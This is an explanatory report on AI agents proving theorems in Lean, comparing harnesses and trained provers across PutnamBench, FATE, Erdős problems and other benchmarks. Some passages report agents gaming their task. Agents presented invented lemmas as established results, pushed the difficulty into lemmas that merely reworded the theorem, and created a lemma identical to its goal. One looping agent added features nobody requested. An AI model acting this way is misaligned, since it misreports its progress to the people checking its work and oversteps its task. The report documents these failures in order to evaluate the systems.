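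Much of the gap between Claude and Gemini came from bad imports rather than from a difference in skill at this kind of mathematics. A Lean file begins by naming the parts of the library it uses. If one of those names is wrong, Lean stops before it reaches the proof, and the iteration is wasted. Bad imports accounted for 56% of the failed attempts by Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models. The Gemini models tended to use names that were incomplete, invented, or from older versions of Lean and Mathlib, even though the prompt specified the version.

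The h1 harness rules this error out by importing all of Mathlib into the file, so the model never has to name the parts. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in both loops with a budget of $20 per problem, and it solved 18 of the 100 problems in AxProverBase and 69 in h1. The imports don't explain the whole difference, because h1 also allows small edits and repeated searches. Gemini 3 Flash trailed Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but overtook it in h1 at a matched budget, so a ranking of models inside one harness can depend as much on the harness as on the models.

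More reasoning before each attempt also helps, and can be cheaper than more attempts. Requena and colleagues found that raising Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens improved its results as much as doubling the number of iterations, and cost less. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at 10,000 tokens. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 problems on its low reasoning setting and 99 on its high setting. The high setting cost about a quarter as much per problem because it needed far fewer compilations.

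### Coding agents with Lean tools

Coding agents such as Claude Code already edit files, run a compiler and respond to its errors, so they can work in Lean without a specially written loop. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes how an engineer at the software verification company had Claude Code translate an old paper on concurrent programs into Lean. Claude Code produced about 2,500 lines, roughly half of the plan.

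The engineer nevertheless thought the work had probably taken longer than doing it by hand. Claude Code often got stuck on an error and kept trying similar fixes. Less often, but with worse results, it misunderstood a concept in a way that didn't break the proof, so Lean's compiler didn't catch the mistake. It then recorded the misunderstanding in the file's comments and relied on those comments later. Adding a package that let the agent inspect proof goals and test snippets made Claude Code noticeably better.

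Liu and colleagues turned this approach into a system, Numina-Lean-Agent. They took Claude Code off the shelf, with Opus 4.5 as its model, and gave it four kinds of help:

- an interface to Lean that shows goals and errors and can try several tactics at the same point in a proof
- LeanDex, a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language
- an informal prover, in which one copy of Gemini 3 Pro drafts a proof in prose and another criticises it, for up to 20 rounds, until three separate checks all find it correct
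- a discussion partner, which lets Claude Code ask other models for ideas

Claude Code decides when to use each of them. The system solved 4 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam without the informal prover and 11 with it. The informal prover runs on a different and capable model, so that gain comes from more than a better harness around Opus 4.5.

The last problem, A5, depended on a lemma about which kind of permutation is most common, and the agent repeatedly got stuck on it. Liu and colleagues suspected that the agent's context, the text a model has in front of it, had grown too long for it to follow instructions well. They gave the lemma to a subagent with a clean context and a hint from another general model, GPT-5.2, and this worked. Moalla and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 alone could solve all 12 problems in h1, including A5, without a special workflow.

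Numina-Lean-Agent can also do things that a pure theorem prover can't. Two people used it to formalise a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results in analysis, in less than two weeks and more than 8,000 lines of Lean. The agent found that one of its lemmas was false in dimension zero and added the missing assumption. This is useful when people are still working out the right statement, but on a benchmark it would count as changing the question, which AxProverBase's reviewer is meant to reject.

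Some of the agent's failures had little to do with mathematics. In one case it failed completely because a proof mixed real numbers with Lean's separate type for non-negative real numbers. Mathematicians switch between the two without comment, but Lean requires an explicit conversion. The agent finished the proof after people rearranged the work to handle the conversions first.

### Restarts and persistence

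The programmer Geoffrey Huntley's Ralph loop is a simpler answer to the problem of long contexts. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates his blog post on it to July 2025. The loop runs a coding agent, discards the conversation, and starts a new copy of the agent on the files the last one left. It repeats this until every item on a task list is done. In *Ralph*, one public implementation, the only memory is the task list, a progress file and the saved history of code changes.

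According to HumanLayer, Huntley warned that a loop left running too long can add things nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Proving a single theorem is safer because the statement is fixed and Lean can check whether the proof is complete.

Moalla and colleagues credit Ralph as one of the inspirations for h1, but h1 lets the model work for a while before each restart and then passes on a summary along with the file. They varied the number of turns between restarts, using Gemini 3 Flash on the PutnamBench sample and Gemini 3.1 Pro on FATE-X, the hard algebra set.

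| Turns before each restart | PutnamBench sample, solved of 100 | FATE-X, solved of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

If the model restarts after every turn, it loses its earlier reasoning and has to reread everything at full price. Vendors charge much less for text that a model has just processed, so long conversations are cheap per turn, but the model works less well in them. Humanfia, another simple loop, starts a fresh session each round and carries over only the proof file and a reviewer's comments. With the same model, GPT-5.5, it solved as many PutnamBench problems as h1 at about five times the cost. Humanfia also lacks h1's direct interface to Lean, so the restarts may not be the main reason for the higher cost.

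The harness also has to keep the model working. Claude Code can end its run without submitting a proof to the checker, or after the checker rejects one. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 63 FATE-X problems using its own tools and 73 using h1's Lean tools and prompt. In h1, where a rejection automatically starts another iteration, the same model solved 83.

Even the wording of the prompt can matter. Moalla and colleagues compared one-line prompts with detailed ones on six open Erdős problems. The detailed prompts told the model, among other things, not to give up because a problem is open. One attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six with the short ones, under the same spending limit for each attempt.

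However, Claude Code did better than a plainer loop on part of *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for formalising advanced mathematics. On 20 problems, only Claude Code succeeded. In 18 of them, the plainer loop followed the same mathematical plan but stopped with one or two gaps left. For Bézout's theorem, which concerns how many points two curves share, the plainer loop added 442 lines and left the central argument unfinished, while Claude Code added 1,740 and completed it. A simple loop can therefore have the right proof in outline and still fail because it stops too soon. These are only the problems that Claude Code alone solved, so they can't show which harness is better overall.

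## The AlphaProof Nexus experiment: four agents on nine open problems

DeepMind bases its claim about simple agentic loops on a comparison of four agents in the AlphaProof Nexus framework. All four use the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Lean proofs, but they differ in whether they can call the trained prover AlphaProof and whether they share a pool of unfinished proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues first ran the agent with both features on hundreds of open problems, then tested the simpler agents on the nine it had solved.

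### The four agents

Every agent starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit, so it can add lemmas and definitions but can't change the theorem.

Agent A, the basic agent, is a set of subagents that don't share information. Each runs a Ralph loop, the restart method that Huntley popularised. In each session, called an episode, the model reasons in ordinary language, edits the file with a search-and-replace tool, and sees Lean's response after each edit. A program called SafeVerify then checks that the theorem is intact and that no extra axiom has been added. If a `sorry` remains, the model writes what it has learned into the file as a comment, and the next episode starts from there. If the check fails, the subagent returns to the previous version of the file. The prompt tells the model to work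 as if there were no next episode. It also mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

Agent B can also send unfinished steps to AlphaProof, which tries to prove or disprove them. A proof goes into the file, and a disproof or failure goes into the model's prompt. AlphaProof runs here in its low-compute search mode, typically with 400 simulations per goal, and without the training on variants of a problem that it used for the hardest olympiad problems.

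Agent C doesn't have AlphaProof, but its subagents save their proof sketches in a shared database and start each new episode from one of them. Agent D has both AlphaProof and the shared database. Each of its episodes allows up to 5 calls to AlphaProof and 90 edits. The prompt includes two other sketches as inspiration, and sometimes an instruction to combine earlier ideas or try something new. D also stores every goal that AlphaProof has settled, so its subagents don't repeat searches.

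### Ranking unfinished proofs

The shared pool comes from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs by keeping the best versions and having a model vary them. That works when each program has a score, such as its speed. Lean reports only whether a proof is complete, and nearly every sketch for an open problem is incomplete, so the search can't use Lean's result to rank them.

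Agents C and D get a score by having a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare sketches. It reads up to seven at a time and ranks them by clarity, plausibility and novelty. Its prompt asks it to prefer a sketch that leaves routine steps unproved over one whose `sorry` hides the main idea. The harness turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. It gives each sketch a strength λ and assumes that a sketch of strength λ₁ ranks above one of strength λ₂ with probability λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂). The rating is

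Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀ λ

A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength, and a 10/11 or 91% chance of ranking higher.

To choose the next sketch to develop, the harness takes the 64 with the highest ratings, rescales those ratings to a number q between 0 and 1, and picks the sketch with the highest value of

score = q + 0.2 × √N / (v + 1)

Here v is how many times the harness has drawn that sketch, and N is the total number of draws from the 64. As in AlphaProof's own search, the second term stops the system from putting all its effort into a sketch that looked best early on.

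The ratings measure how promising a sketch looks to a language model, which may have little to do with how close it is to a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated sketches from a random sample of the problems that D failed to solve. Often D had moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that merely reworded the theorem, and telling it not to didn't help. For several problems, the best sketches relied on lemmas that D had invented but presented as established results. Both kinds of sketch still contained a `sorry`, so Lean would never have accepted them as proofs, despite their high ratings.

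### The main run

In early February 2026, Formal Conjectures, a public collection maintained by DeepMind, held 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. D attempted all of them, stopping after 3,000 episodes if it had no proof. It resolved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares this with the mathematician Terence Tao's earlier estimate of a one to two percent success rate for AI on Erdős problems.

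The search ran for hours or days without human help, but people wrote the formal statements beforehand. After each success, experts on the team checked that the formal statement matched the original conjecture. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes how one of these experts, Gergely Bérczi, chose suitable problems for the wider project, validated solutions and helped write up the proofs in ordinary language.

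The nine statements come from seven numbered problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists problems 26, 125, 152 and 846 as unambiguously resolved. Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. The result on problem 741 depended on deciding what "density" meant. D settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, so both problems remain open.

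Some of the nine problems had easier solutions than their age suggests. The two parts of problem 12 date from 1970, and several earlier papers contain partial results on them. After DeepMind released D's proofs, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the original paper would have answered both. The result on problem 846 also follows from an argument that other mathematicians had already made, and an internal OpenAI model found it independently. The proof for problem 138 takes two short paragraphs in ordinary language. If a problem has a short solution that people have overlooked, many independent attempts may find it, so such problems could suit agent A particularly well.

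D also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had picked 500 out of 2,649, leaving out trivial and famous ones, and translated them into Lean; a Lean upgrade then made eight unusable. Before trying each conjecture, D had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms, to catch bad translations. It proved 44 (9%) that reviewers accepted as correctly stated and new. One gives an approximation for the number of subsets of {1, …, n} whose average is a whole number. Tsoukalas and colleagues think few people had worked on this conjecture, and value the proof mainly for sparing an expert a tedious check.

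In other research, D proved a faster convergence rate for an optimisation algorithm. The researchers had marked the algorithm's step-size schedule as editable, so D could look for a schedule and a proof at the same time. D also solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of which had been open for about fifteen years. Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't compare the four agents on any of this work.

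### Problem 125 from statement to proof

Problem 125, open since 1996, concerns two sets of numbers. S contains the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27 and so on), and T contains the numbers whose base-4 form uses only those digits (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64 and so on). The problem is to determine whether the sums of a member of S and a member of T have positive lower density. The lower density is the lowest level to which the share of sums among the numbers up to N keeps returning as N grows.

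Counting pairs doesn't settle the question. Up to N, S has roughly N^0.63 members and T has roughly N^0.5, which gives about N^1.13 pairs. That would be enough to cover every number up to N if the sums didn't coincide so often.

D's proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of S below 243 is 121, and the largest member of T below 243 is 85. No sum can therefore fall between 207 and 242. The rest of the proof shows that gaps like this recur at every scale:

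1. Choose k and m so that 3^k and 4^m are nearly equal, and call the smaller one M.
2. Split each member of S into 3^k × s plus a lower part. Since the digits are all 0 or 1, s is also in S, and the lower part is less than half of 3^k.
3. Split each member of T in the same way into 4^m × t plus a lower part, which is less than a third of 4^m.
4. If the two powers were equal, the sum would be M × (s + t) plus a remainder of at most about 5/6 of M. Divide the number line into blocks of length M. Sums would appear only in blocks whose number, s + t, is itself such a sum, and would fill at most five sixths of each.
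5. The powers are never exactly equal, which adds an error of (4^m − 3^k) × t. But ln 4 / ln 3 is irrational, so k and m can make the ratio of the powers as close to 1 as necessary. With a small enough error, the density up to M × N is at most 0.99 times the density up to N.
6. Repeat from the new, larger scale. After r rounds the density is at most 0.99^r, which tends to zero.

The lower density is therefore zero, so the answer to the question is no. The proof leaves open whether the share of sums returns to a positive level at other scales.

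The first Lean version of the problem used natural density, which requires the share to converge to a limit. Agent D proved that version, which alerted people to the ambiguity. They changed the statement to use lower density, and D solved that version too. Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce a session in which AlphaProof closed all but one of the gaps in a proof sketch. Gemini split the remaining goal into three simpler lemmas, and a second call to AlphaProof finished the proof.

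### Running the simpler agents

Agents C and D need several subagents to fill the pool, so Tsoukalas and colleagues made ten runs per problem, each with ten subagents. The subagents of A and B don't interact, so the researchers made 100 runs with one subagent each and grouped them afterwards into chunks of K, counting a chunk as a success if any run in it found a proof. The success rate of the chunks estimates pass@K for a single subagent. With K = 10, the 100 runs make ten chunks, which can be compared with ten runs of D.

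The cost of a successful chunk is the total cost of running all its subagents until the first proof appears. If ten subagents each cost $10 an hour and one found a proof after three hours, the chunk would cost $300, although the successful subagent accounted for only $30.

Agent A solved all nine problems. A table in the supplementary results gives each agent's number of successes out of ten, with ten subagents at a time. The table omits five statements, on each of which every agent succeeded at least nine times.

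| Problem | A: basic loop | B: with AlphaProof | C: with shared pool | D: with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, first part | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 (variant) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The rates for all nine statements add up to an average of 7.9 solved in one pass with ten subagents for A and 7.2 for D, so the elaborate agent, D, has no overall lead on solve rate alone. But all of A's successes on problem 125 fell in one chunk, so that result probably comes from a single run out of 100.

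The cost comparison is more mixed. D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but roughly half as cost-efficient on the others in the main comparison. Every configuration solved the second part of problem 741 for less than $25 on average, while at least one averaged more than $1,000 on the first part of problem 12. Running times followed much the same pattern as costs.

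These costs cover only successful attempts. At the rates in the table, someone using A on problem 125 should expect about nine failed groups of ten subagents for each success, compared with one for D. D therefore probably saves more on that problem than the published figures show. D looks worse than A on problem 152, where its success rate is lower.

The plotted costs for B and D also leave out AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that including it changed nothing beyond the margin of error. The omission hardly matters for a problem that costs several hundred dollars. It could matter for the cheapest problems, although AlphaProof was presumably also used less on those.

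Because C and D were expensive to run, their results are single estimates with no measure of variance. Five successes in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, and one in ten with a rate up to about 45%. D's advantage on problem 125 could therefore be much smaller or larger than it looks.

With that caution, the table suggests what each feature adds. Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop made little difference. The pool without AlphaProof did worse than the basic loop on all four problems, and a version of D with a single subagent drawing on the pool did worse than A. The two features together did best on problem 125, where neither did much alone. The pool may help only when several subagents add to it and AlphaProof can quickly settle the smaller goals, but ten runs per problem are too few to establish that.

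### The choice of problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the nine problems because D had already solved them. They did not run A on the other 344, so the experiment does not show how many of those A would have solved. A could at most match D's nine, even if it would have solved problems that D missed.

This selection favours D because it excludes problems that only A could solve, which makes A's performance more impressive. But replicating known successes is easier than making the discoveries. Researchers who started with only A would have had to decide how long to persist with each of 353 problems, without knowing which nine were worth 100 runs.

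Problem 152 shows how much luck can affect such a list. D solved it in the main run but in only one of ten later attempts. If the odds were similar in the main run, D was lucky to solve it and probably missed other equally hard problems that either agent might solve on another try. The odds may have differed, though, because the main run allowed 3,000 episodes and the later comparison stopped after 48 hours.

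The selection of problems also limits the cost comparison. Most of the computing in a survey of open problems is spent on problems that remain unsolved, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their costs per solved problem exclude the large expense of finding the tractable ones. Agent A is cheaper on most of the nine, but nobody knows which agent would be cheaper for the whole survey.

Running A on all 353 statements, or on a random sample of them, would remove the bias. A later benchmark, OEIS Open, comes closer to this because it tests models on the same 492 OEIS conjectures whether or not D solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither a more elaborate agent, with subagents and persistent memory, nor an offline library of mathematics papers improved accuracy there over a basic loop with few tools. This result supports simple harnesses on a larger set of problems, though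 the elaborate agent did not have D's ratings or AlphaProof.

### Why the basic agent did so well

The result surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues. They had chosen D for the main run because simple loops had done poorly on competition benchmarks. They attribute A's success to better language models and to the compiler's feedback, which keeps the model's reasoning tied to what Lean will accept.

Further runs support the first part of this explanation. The researchers ran two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in the basic loop with 100 subagents and 24 hours per problem. Neither solved any of the nine, and Flash still solved none when it could call AlphaProof. The harness was the same, so the stronger model made the difference. The researchers didn't run Gemini 3.1 Pro without the compiler's feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feedback helped. The best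 evidence for its effect is the ablation by Requena and colleagues, in which feedback helped more than any other part of the loop.

AlphaProof on its own also solved none of the nine. This was the experiment's only test of a specialised system without a general model, and it didn't use AlphaProof at full strength. AlphaProof had about 64 TPU-hours per problem and no training on variants, while its largest olympiad runs used that training and 500 TPU-days. Agents A and D use the same general model, so comparing them mainly tests the harness. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a strong general model can do without an elaborate harness than that such a model has overtaken the best specialised provers.

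Tsoukalas and colleagues write that D's remaining advantage on the hardest problems "may diminish" as language models improve. They also note that their successes came mostly in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts.

In May 2026 they wrote that most Erdős problems were still out of reach. Bloom later picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, for their difficulty and interest. In the first tests, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release. The benchmark's own harness gives a general model subagents and memory but no trained prover, so it doesn't test a loop as simple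 as A.

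## Benchmark comparisons between general agents and trained provers

The AlphaProof Nexus experiment compared harnesses around one general model. Most of the evidence on how general models compare with provers trained for Lean comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of Lean statements on which many teams report scores. PutnamBench has 672 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. FATE covers abstract and commutative algebra at three levels, M, H and X, with X the hardest. LeanCat covers category theory, an abstract language for describing mathematical structures. Lean-IMO-Bench has 60 olympiad-style problems, half Basic and half Advanced, which Lean experts translated into Lean by hand.

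### AxProverBase against trained provers

Requena and colleagues ran their finished agent, AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5, once on each problem for up to 50 rounds. They then compared its scores with the best published scores of other provers.

| Prover | Weights | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxProverBase | general | 54.7% | 66% | 24% | 59% |
| Kimina-Prover | trained for Lean | 1.5% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
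| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | trained for Lean | 7.1% | 3% | 0% | 9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | trained for Lean | 13.0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Hilbert | both kinds | 70.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | trained for Lean | 87.9% | 80% | 33% | not reported |

AxProverBase scores far higher than the three trained provers that anyone can download, but lower than ByteDance's trained prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, on every benchmark where both have a score. Seed-Prover's lead is largest on the competition problems and smaller in algebra.

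On LeanCat, the harness matters more than the choice between a general model and a trained prover. Without a harness, Opus 4.5 proved 8.25% of the theorems in one attempt, about as many as the best open prover proved in 32 attempts. With the AxProverBase harness, Opus 4.5 proved 59%.

The systems in the table had very different budgets. Seed-Prover 1.5 had the equivalent of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem. The open provers made between 184 and 1,024 separate attempts per PutnamBench problem, and one of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, is about 20 times as large as another, Goedel-Prover-V2. Hilbert needed 1,840 attempts to reach 70%. Requena and colleagues give its single-attempt score as 45.9% in one place and 55.9% in another. The higher figure would put it level with AxProverBase, although Hilbert processed about 1.9 billion tokens per problem and AxProverBase about 4 million.

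AxProverBase could also search the web, where solutions to past Putnam problems are easy to find. Requena and colleagues defend this by arguing that the main difficulty is writing Lean that compiles. Their ablation partly supports them, since library and web search together added less than feedback or memory. But a proof in ordinary language can help a lot inside a harness, as it did for Numina-Lean-Agent, so web search may account for some of the score. The training data for any of these models may also have included solutions. This applies to the trained provers too, since developers usually build them from general models.

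The table also dates from around the start of 2026, and simple loops have since passed Seed-Prover's published scores. Moalla and colleagues' loop, h1, solved 89% of PutnamBench with a general DeepSeek model and 83% of FATE-X with Claude Opus 4.8.

### LEAP and the value of an elaborate harness

*LEAP*, from a team largely at Google, describes an agent that uses only a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but has much more structure than a simple loop. LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly by drafting an argument in ordinary language, translating it into Lean and revising it using the compiler's messages. If that fails, it writes a proof sketch that derives the goal from several new lemmas. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal, and a second call to the model judges whether they are easier to prove than the goal. LEAP then treats each accepted lemma as a new goal.

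LEAP stores all this in a graph. A goal can have several sketches and is proved if any one of them succeeds, but a sketch succeeds only if all its lemmas are proved. Sketches that need the same lemma share one entry in the graph, so LEAP proves it only once. LEAP can also record lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but a later one might.

*LEAP* reports the following results on Lean-IMO-Bench. The two systems without a harness had 128 attempts at each problem, and the others had two full runs.

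| System | Basic, of 30 | Advanced, of 30 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Hilbert | 11 | 2 | 22% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Aristotle | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 | 57% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 | 60% |
| LEAP | 25 | 17 | 70% |

The paper summarises the gain as a rise from under 10% to 70%. The starting figure is about 2% with one attempt per problem, and 12% if a problem counts as solved when at least one of 128 attempts succeeds.

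Aristotle, Harmonic's trained system, reached 48%. Two agents without special training for Lean beat it, and most of their advantage came from the Advanced problems. Beating Aristotle is better evidence for general models than beating Goedel-Prover-V2, because Aristotle had reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad. Geometry accounted for little of LEAP's lead over Aristotle, since LEAP solved two of the 14 geometry problems and Aristotle one, while LEAP led by 40 to 28 on the other problems.

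The same results are evidence against simple harnesses. When the LEAP team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one attempt and up to 20 revisions, it solved 11 of the 30 Basic problems. That was more than it solved with 128 separate attempts, but the full LEAP system solved 25. Numina-Lean-Agent, which lets the coding agent organise its own work, also did much worse than LEAP when both used only Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the LEAP team had adapted Numina-Lean-Agent to a model it wasn't built around, and 20 revisions is a short run. With the same Gemini model, h1 solved 99 of 100 PutnamBench problems, and no loop in the Lean-IMO-Bench comparison ran for as long as h1 did.

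Feedback did not help Goedel-Prover-V2 in this test, although its developers had trained it to repair proofs. It solved three Basic problems with 128 separate attempts and two with a single attempt followed by 20 revisions. These numbers are small, but they suggest that running the open provers in a feedback loop wouldn't have closed their gap with AxProverBase.

The LEAP team tested the reviewing step on only one problem, A5 from the 2025 Putnam. LEAP proved it within two runs, but did not prove it in eight runs without the reviewer. In one failed run, it unfolded the definitions in a goal to create a lemma, then folded them back to create a second lemma identical to the goal. Lean accepted each step because a statement implies itself. The most elaborate AlphaProof Nexus agent got stuck in a similar way, writing helper lemmas that only reworded the theorem.

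Without web search, LEAP also proved all nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. DeepMind's basic agent can prove them too, so the result doesn't show that such problems require LEAP's graph.

### Four perfect scores on the 2025 Putnam

The twelve problems on the Putnam of 6 December 2025 could not have been in any model's training data at the time. The median human score was 2 points out of 120. At least four systems have since proved all twelve in Lean.

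| System | Model | Design published | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | not public | no | 43 or 45 hours |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with advice from other general models | yes | 65 hours |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 14 hours |
| MerLean-Prover | Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 13 hours |

AxiomProver was first. Axiom, its developer, reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that an official proctor sent the company each half of the Putnam exam as that half began. AxiomProver had finished eight problems when the exam ended and proved the other four over the following days. Axiom Math's public release of the proofs, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, calls the prover an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble". In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) list it among fully closed commercial products and say they have no idea how its harness works. Outsiders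 therefore cannot use its result as evidence for or against specially trained weights.

Liu and colleagues ran Numina-Lean-Agent in January 2026 with internet search turned off. A participant in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of the Lean community's discussions, asked whether people had chosen the agent's settings after seeing the problems. The participant argued that if people had tried several settings and looked at the results each time, the outcome would be closer to a collaboration between people and AI.

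*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a harness in which the model plays three roles. A planner breaks the theorem into a list of smaller statements, a Lean writer works on them one at a time, and a checker answers single yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, whether to split it, or whether the Lean file still proves the intended statement. When a step fails, the planner rewrites the list. In one proof about permutation groups, the plan grew from 6 statements to 32. Li and colleagues call the harness relatively simple, but it does much more than run a model in a loop with a compiler.

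Two trained systems came close. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 problems. Aristotle solved 10 in the results that Li and colleagues reproduce and 9 when the LEAP team ran it. Only the first list of Aristotle's solutions includes B5 and B6, and only the second includes B4. Together, the two lists include every problem except A5. A difference of one or two problems on a test this short may be due to luck.

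The total times are a poor guide to efficiency. Liu and colleagues ran every operation in sequence, whereas a system that proves several lemmas at once can finish sooner with the same amount of computing. LEAP and MerLean-Prover also used newer models, and their results appeared months after AxiomProver's proofs became public. The reported totals also vary between papers. One gives AxiomProver's total as 2,577 minutes and another gives 2,682, mostly because their times for B5 differ by 100 minutes.

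All three published designs use general models in fairly elaborate harnesses, but Moalla and colleagues later solved the same twelve problems using GPT-5.2 in h1. By the end of 2026, the 2025 Putnam no longer distinguished between the leading designs.

### Unfinished proofs in live projects

Competition problems are self-contained, but people working in Lean usually need a lemma that depends on their own project's definitions. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra et al., 2026) collects statements from 78 public projects where somebody has left a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and tests provers on 1,000 recent ones. Most of these statements had no published proof, so leaked solutions are less of a worry than on PutnamBench.

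| Approach | Solved |
|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 32 attempts | 7.7% |
| Standard Lean tactics, no AI | 8.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 attempts | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 32 attempts | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 32 attempts | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, up to 16 rounds with feedback | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 16 rounds with feedback | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with feedback and library search | 30.3% |
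| Every approach tested, combined | 35.7% |

Kimina-Prover did worse than a fixed list of standard tactics. A simple loop around a cheap general model did best, although it had only half as many rounds as the other models had attempts. The combined score was even higher because the approaches solved different tasks, and the tactics closed some gaps that none of the language models could close.

One task came from a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement. The prover had to show that if a path is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left, squaring the length of its value at each moment preserves this property. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote an outline and left every step as `sorry`. Gemini 3 Flash with a search tool cited a library theorem that doesn't exist. Without the search tool, the same model looked at the project's own definition of the property and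 proved its two parts directly.

Letson and colleagues attribute the trained provers' weak results to their training, which was mainly on competition problems, older versions of Lean and whole theorems instead of gaps inside a proof. The comparison also leaves out the strongest trained systems, because the terms of use for many closed provers don't allow this kind of testing. It shows that general models are more useful than the small open provers for everyday work in Lean, but not how general models compare with Aristotle or Seed-Prover 1.5. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some of the gaps may require proving false statements.

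### Long theorems and whole papers

FormalQualBench tests longer proofs, using 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Li and colleagues report that MerLean-Prover proved ten of them, one after the four-hour limit. OpenGauss, an open-source agent, proved eight, and Aristotle six, though nobody has validated Aristotle's results. The general coding agents Codex and Claude Code proved five and four in their plain versions. The systems used different models, and with only 23 theorems, most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The results don't show a clear advantage for either trained weights or general coding agents.

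In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several harnesses to isolate the harness's effect. Their own harness, also called Turing Agent, has separate agents for statements and proofs, a graph of lemmas and a pool of lessons from earlier attempts. On 248 theorems from two Lean projects, DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved 82.7% in Turing Agent and 86.7% in plain Claude Code. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent was ahead by 2.4 percentage points. Turing Agent's extra components therefore made little difference to proofs when the task supplied the formal statement, an informal proof and the project's own lemmas.

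The choice of harness made a large difference when the agents had to write the formal statements themselves. Chen and colleagues asked each system to translate 143 theorems from computer science papers into Lean, and had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether each translation kept the theorem's meaning. Turing Agent got 62% right with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 57% with GLM-5.3, while Claude Code got 29% and 41% with the same models. An elaborate harness can help more with this task because the compiler's messages don't show when a statement has been translated incorrectly.

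LeanMarathon combines both tasks, since it formalises whole research papers. One agent drafts a Lean outline of the paper, with a statement and an informal proof for every lemma, and a second compares the outline's main theorems with the paper's. Worker agents then prove lemmas in parallel, each restricted to its own part of the file, and another agent repairs the outline when a worker reports that a statement is wrong. All the agents run on GPT-5.5 without web access. In three runs, they formalised seven main theorems from two number theory papers and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in total. At least one of the seven, the divisibility-chain theorem, had never been formalised.

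Zhang and colleagues gave Aristotle the same kind of input. After more than 40 hours on the first paper, it had written 751 lines and left the two deepest results unproved. They gave it a single theorem from the second paper, and after 24 hours it returned a 24-line file with that theorem still marked `sorry`.

Special training may not be the reason Aristotle failed. An earlier version of LeanMarathon also failed on the first paper. After about twelve days, its file contained 26 uses of `sorry`, and it had proved none of the main theorems. Zhang and colleagues then let the repair agent read the original paper and stopped workers from giving up on a lemma just because its proof was long. The new version finished in about three days. If those two changes were enough for LeanMarathon, Aristotle might also need a different harness more than different weights.

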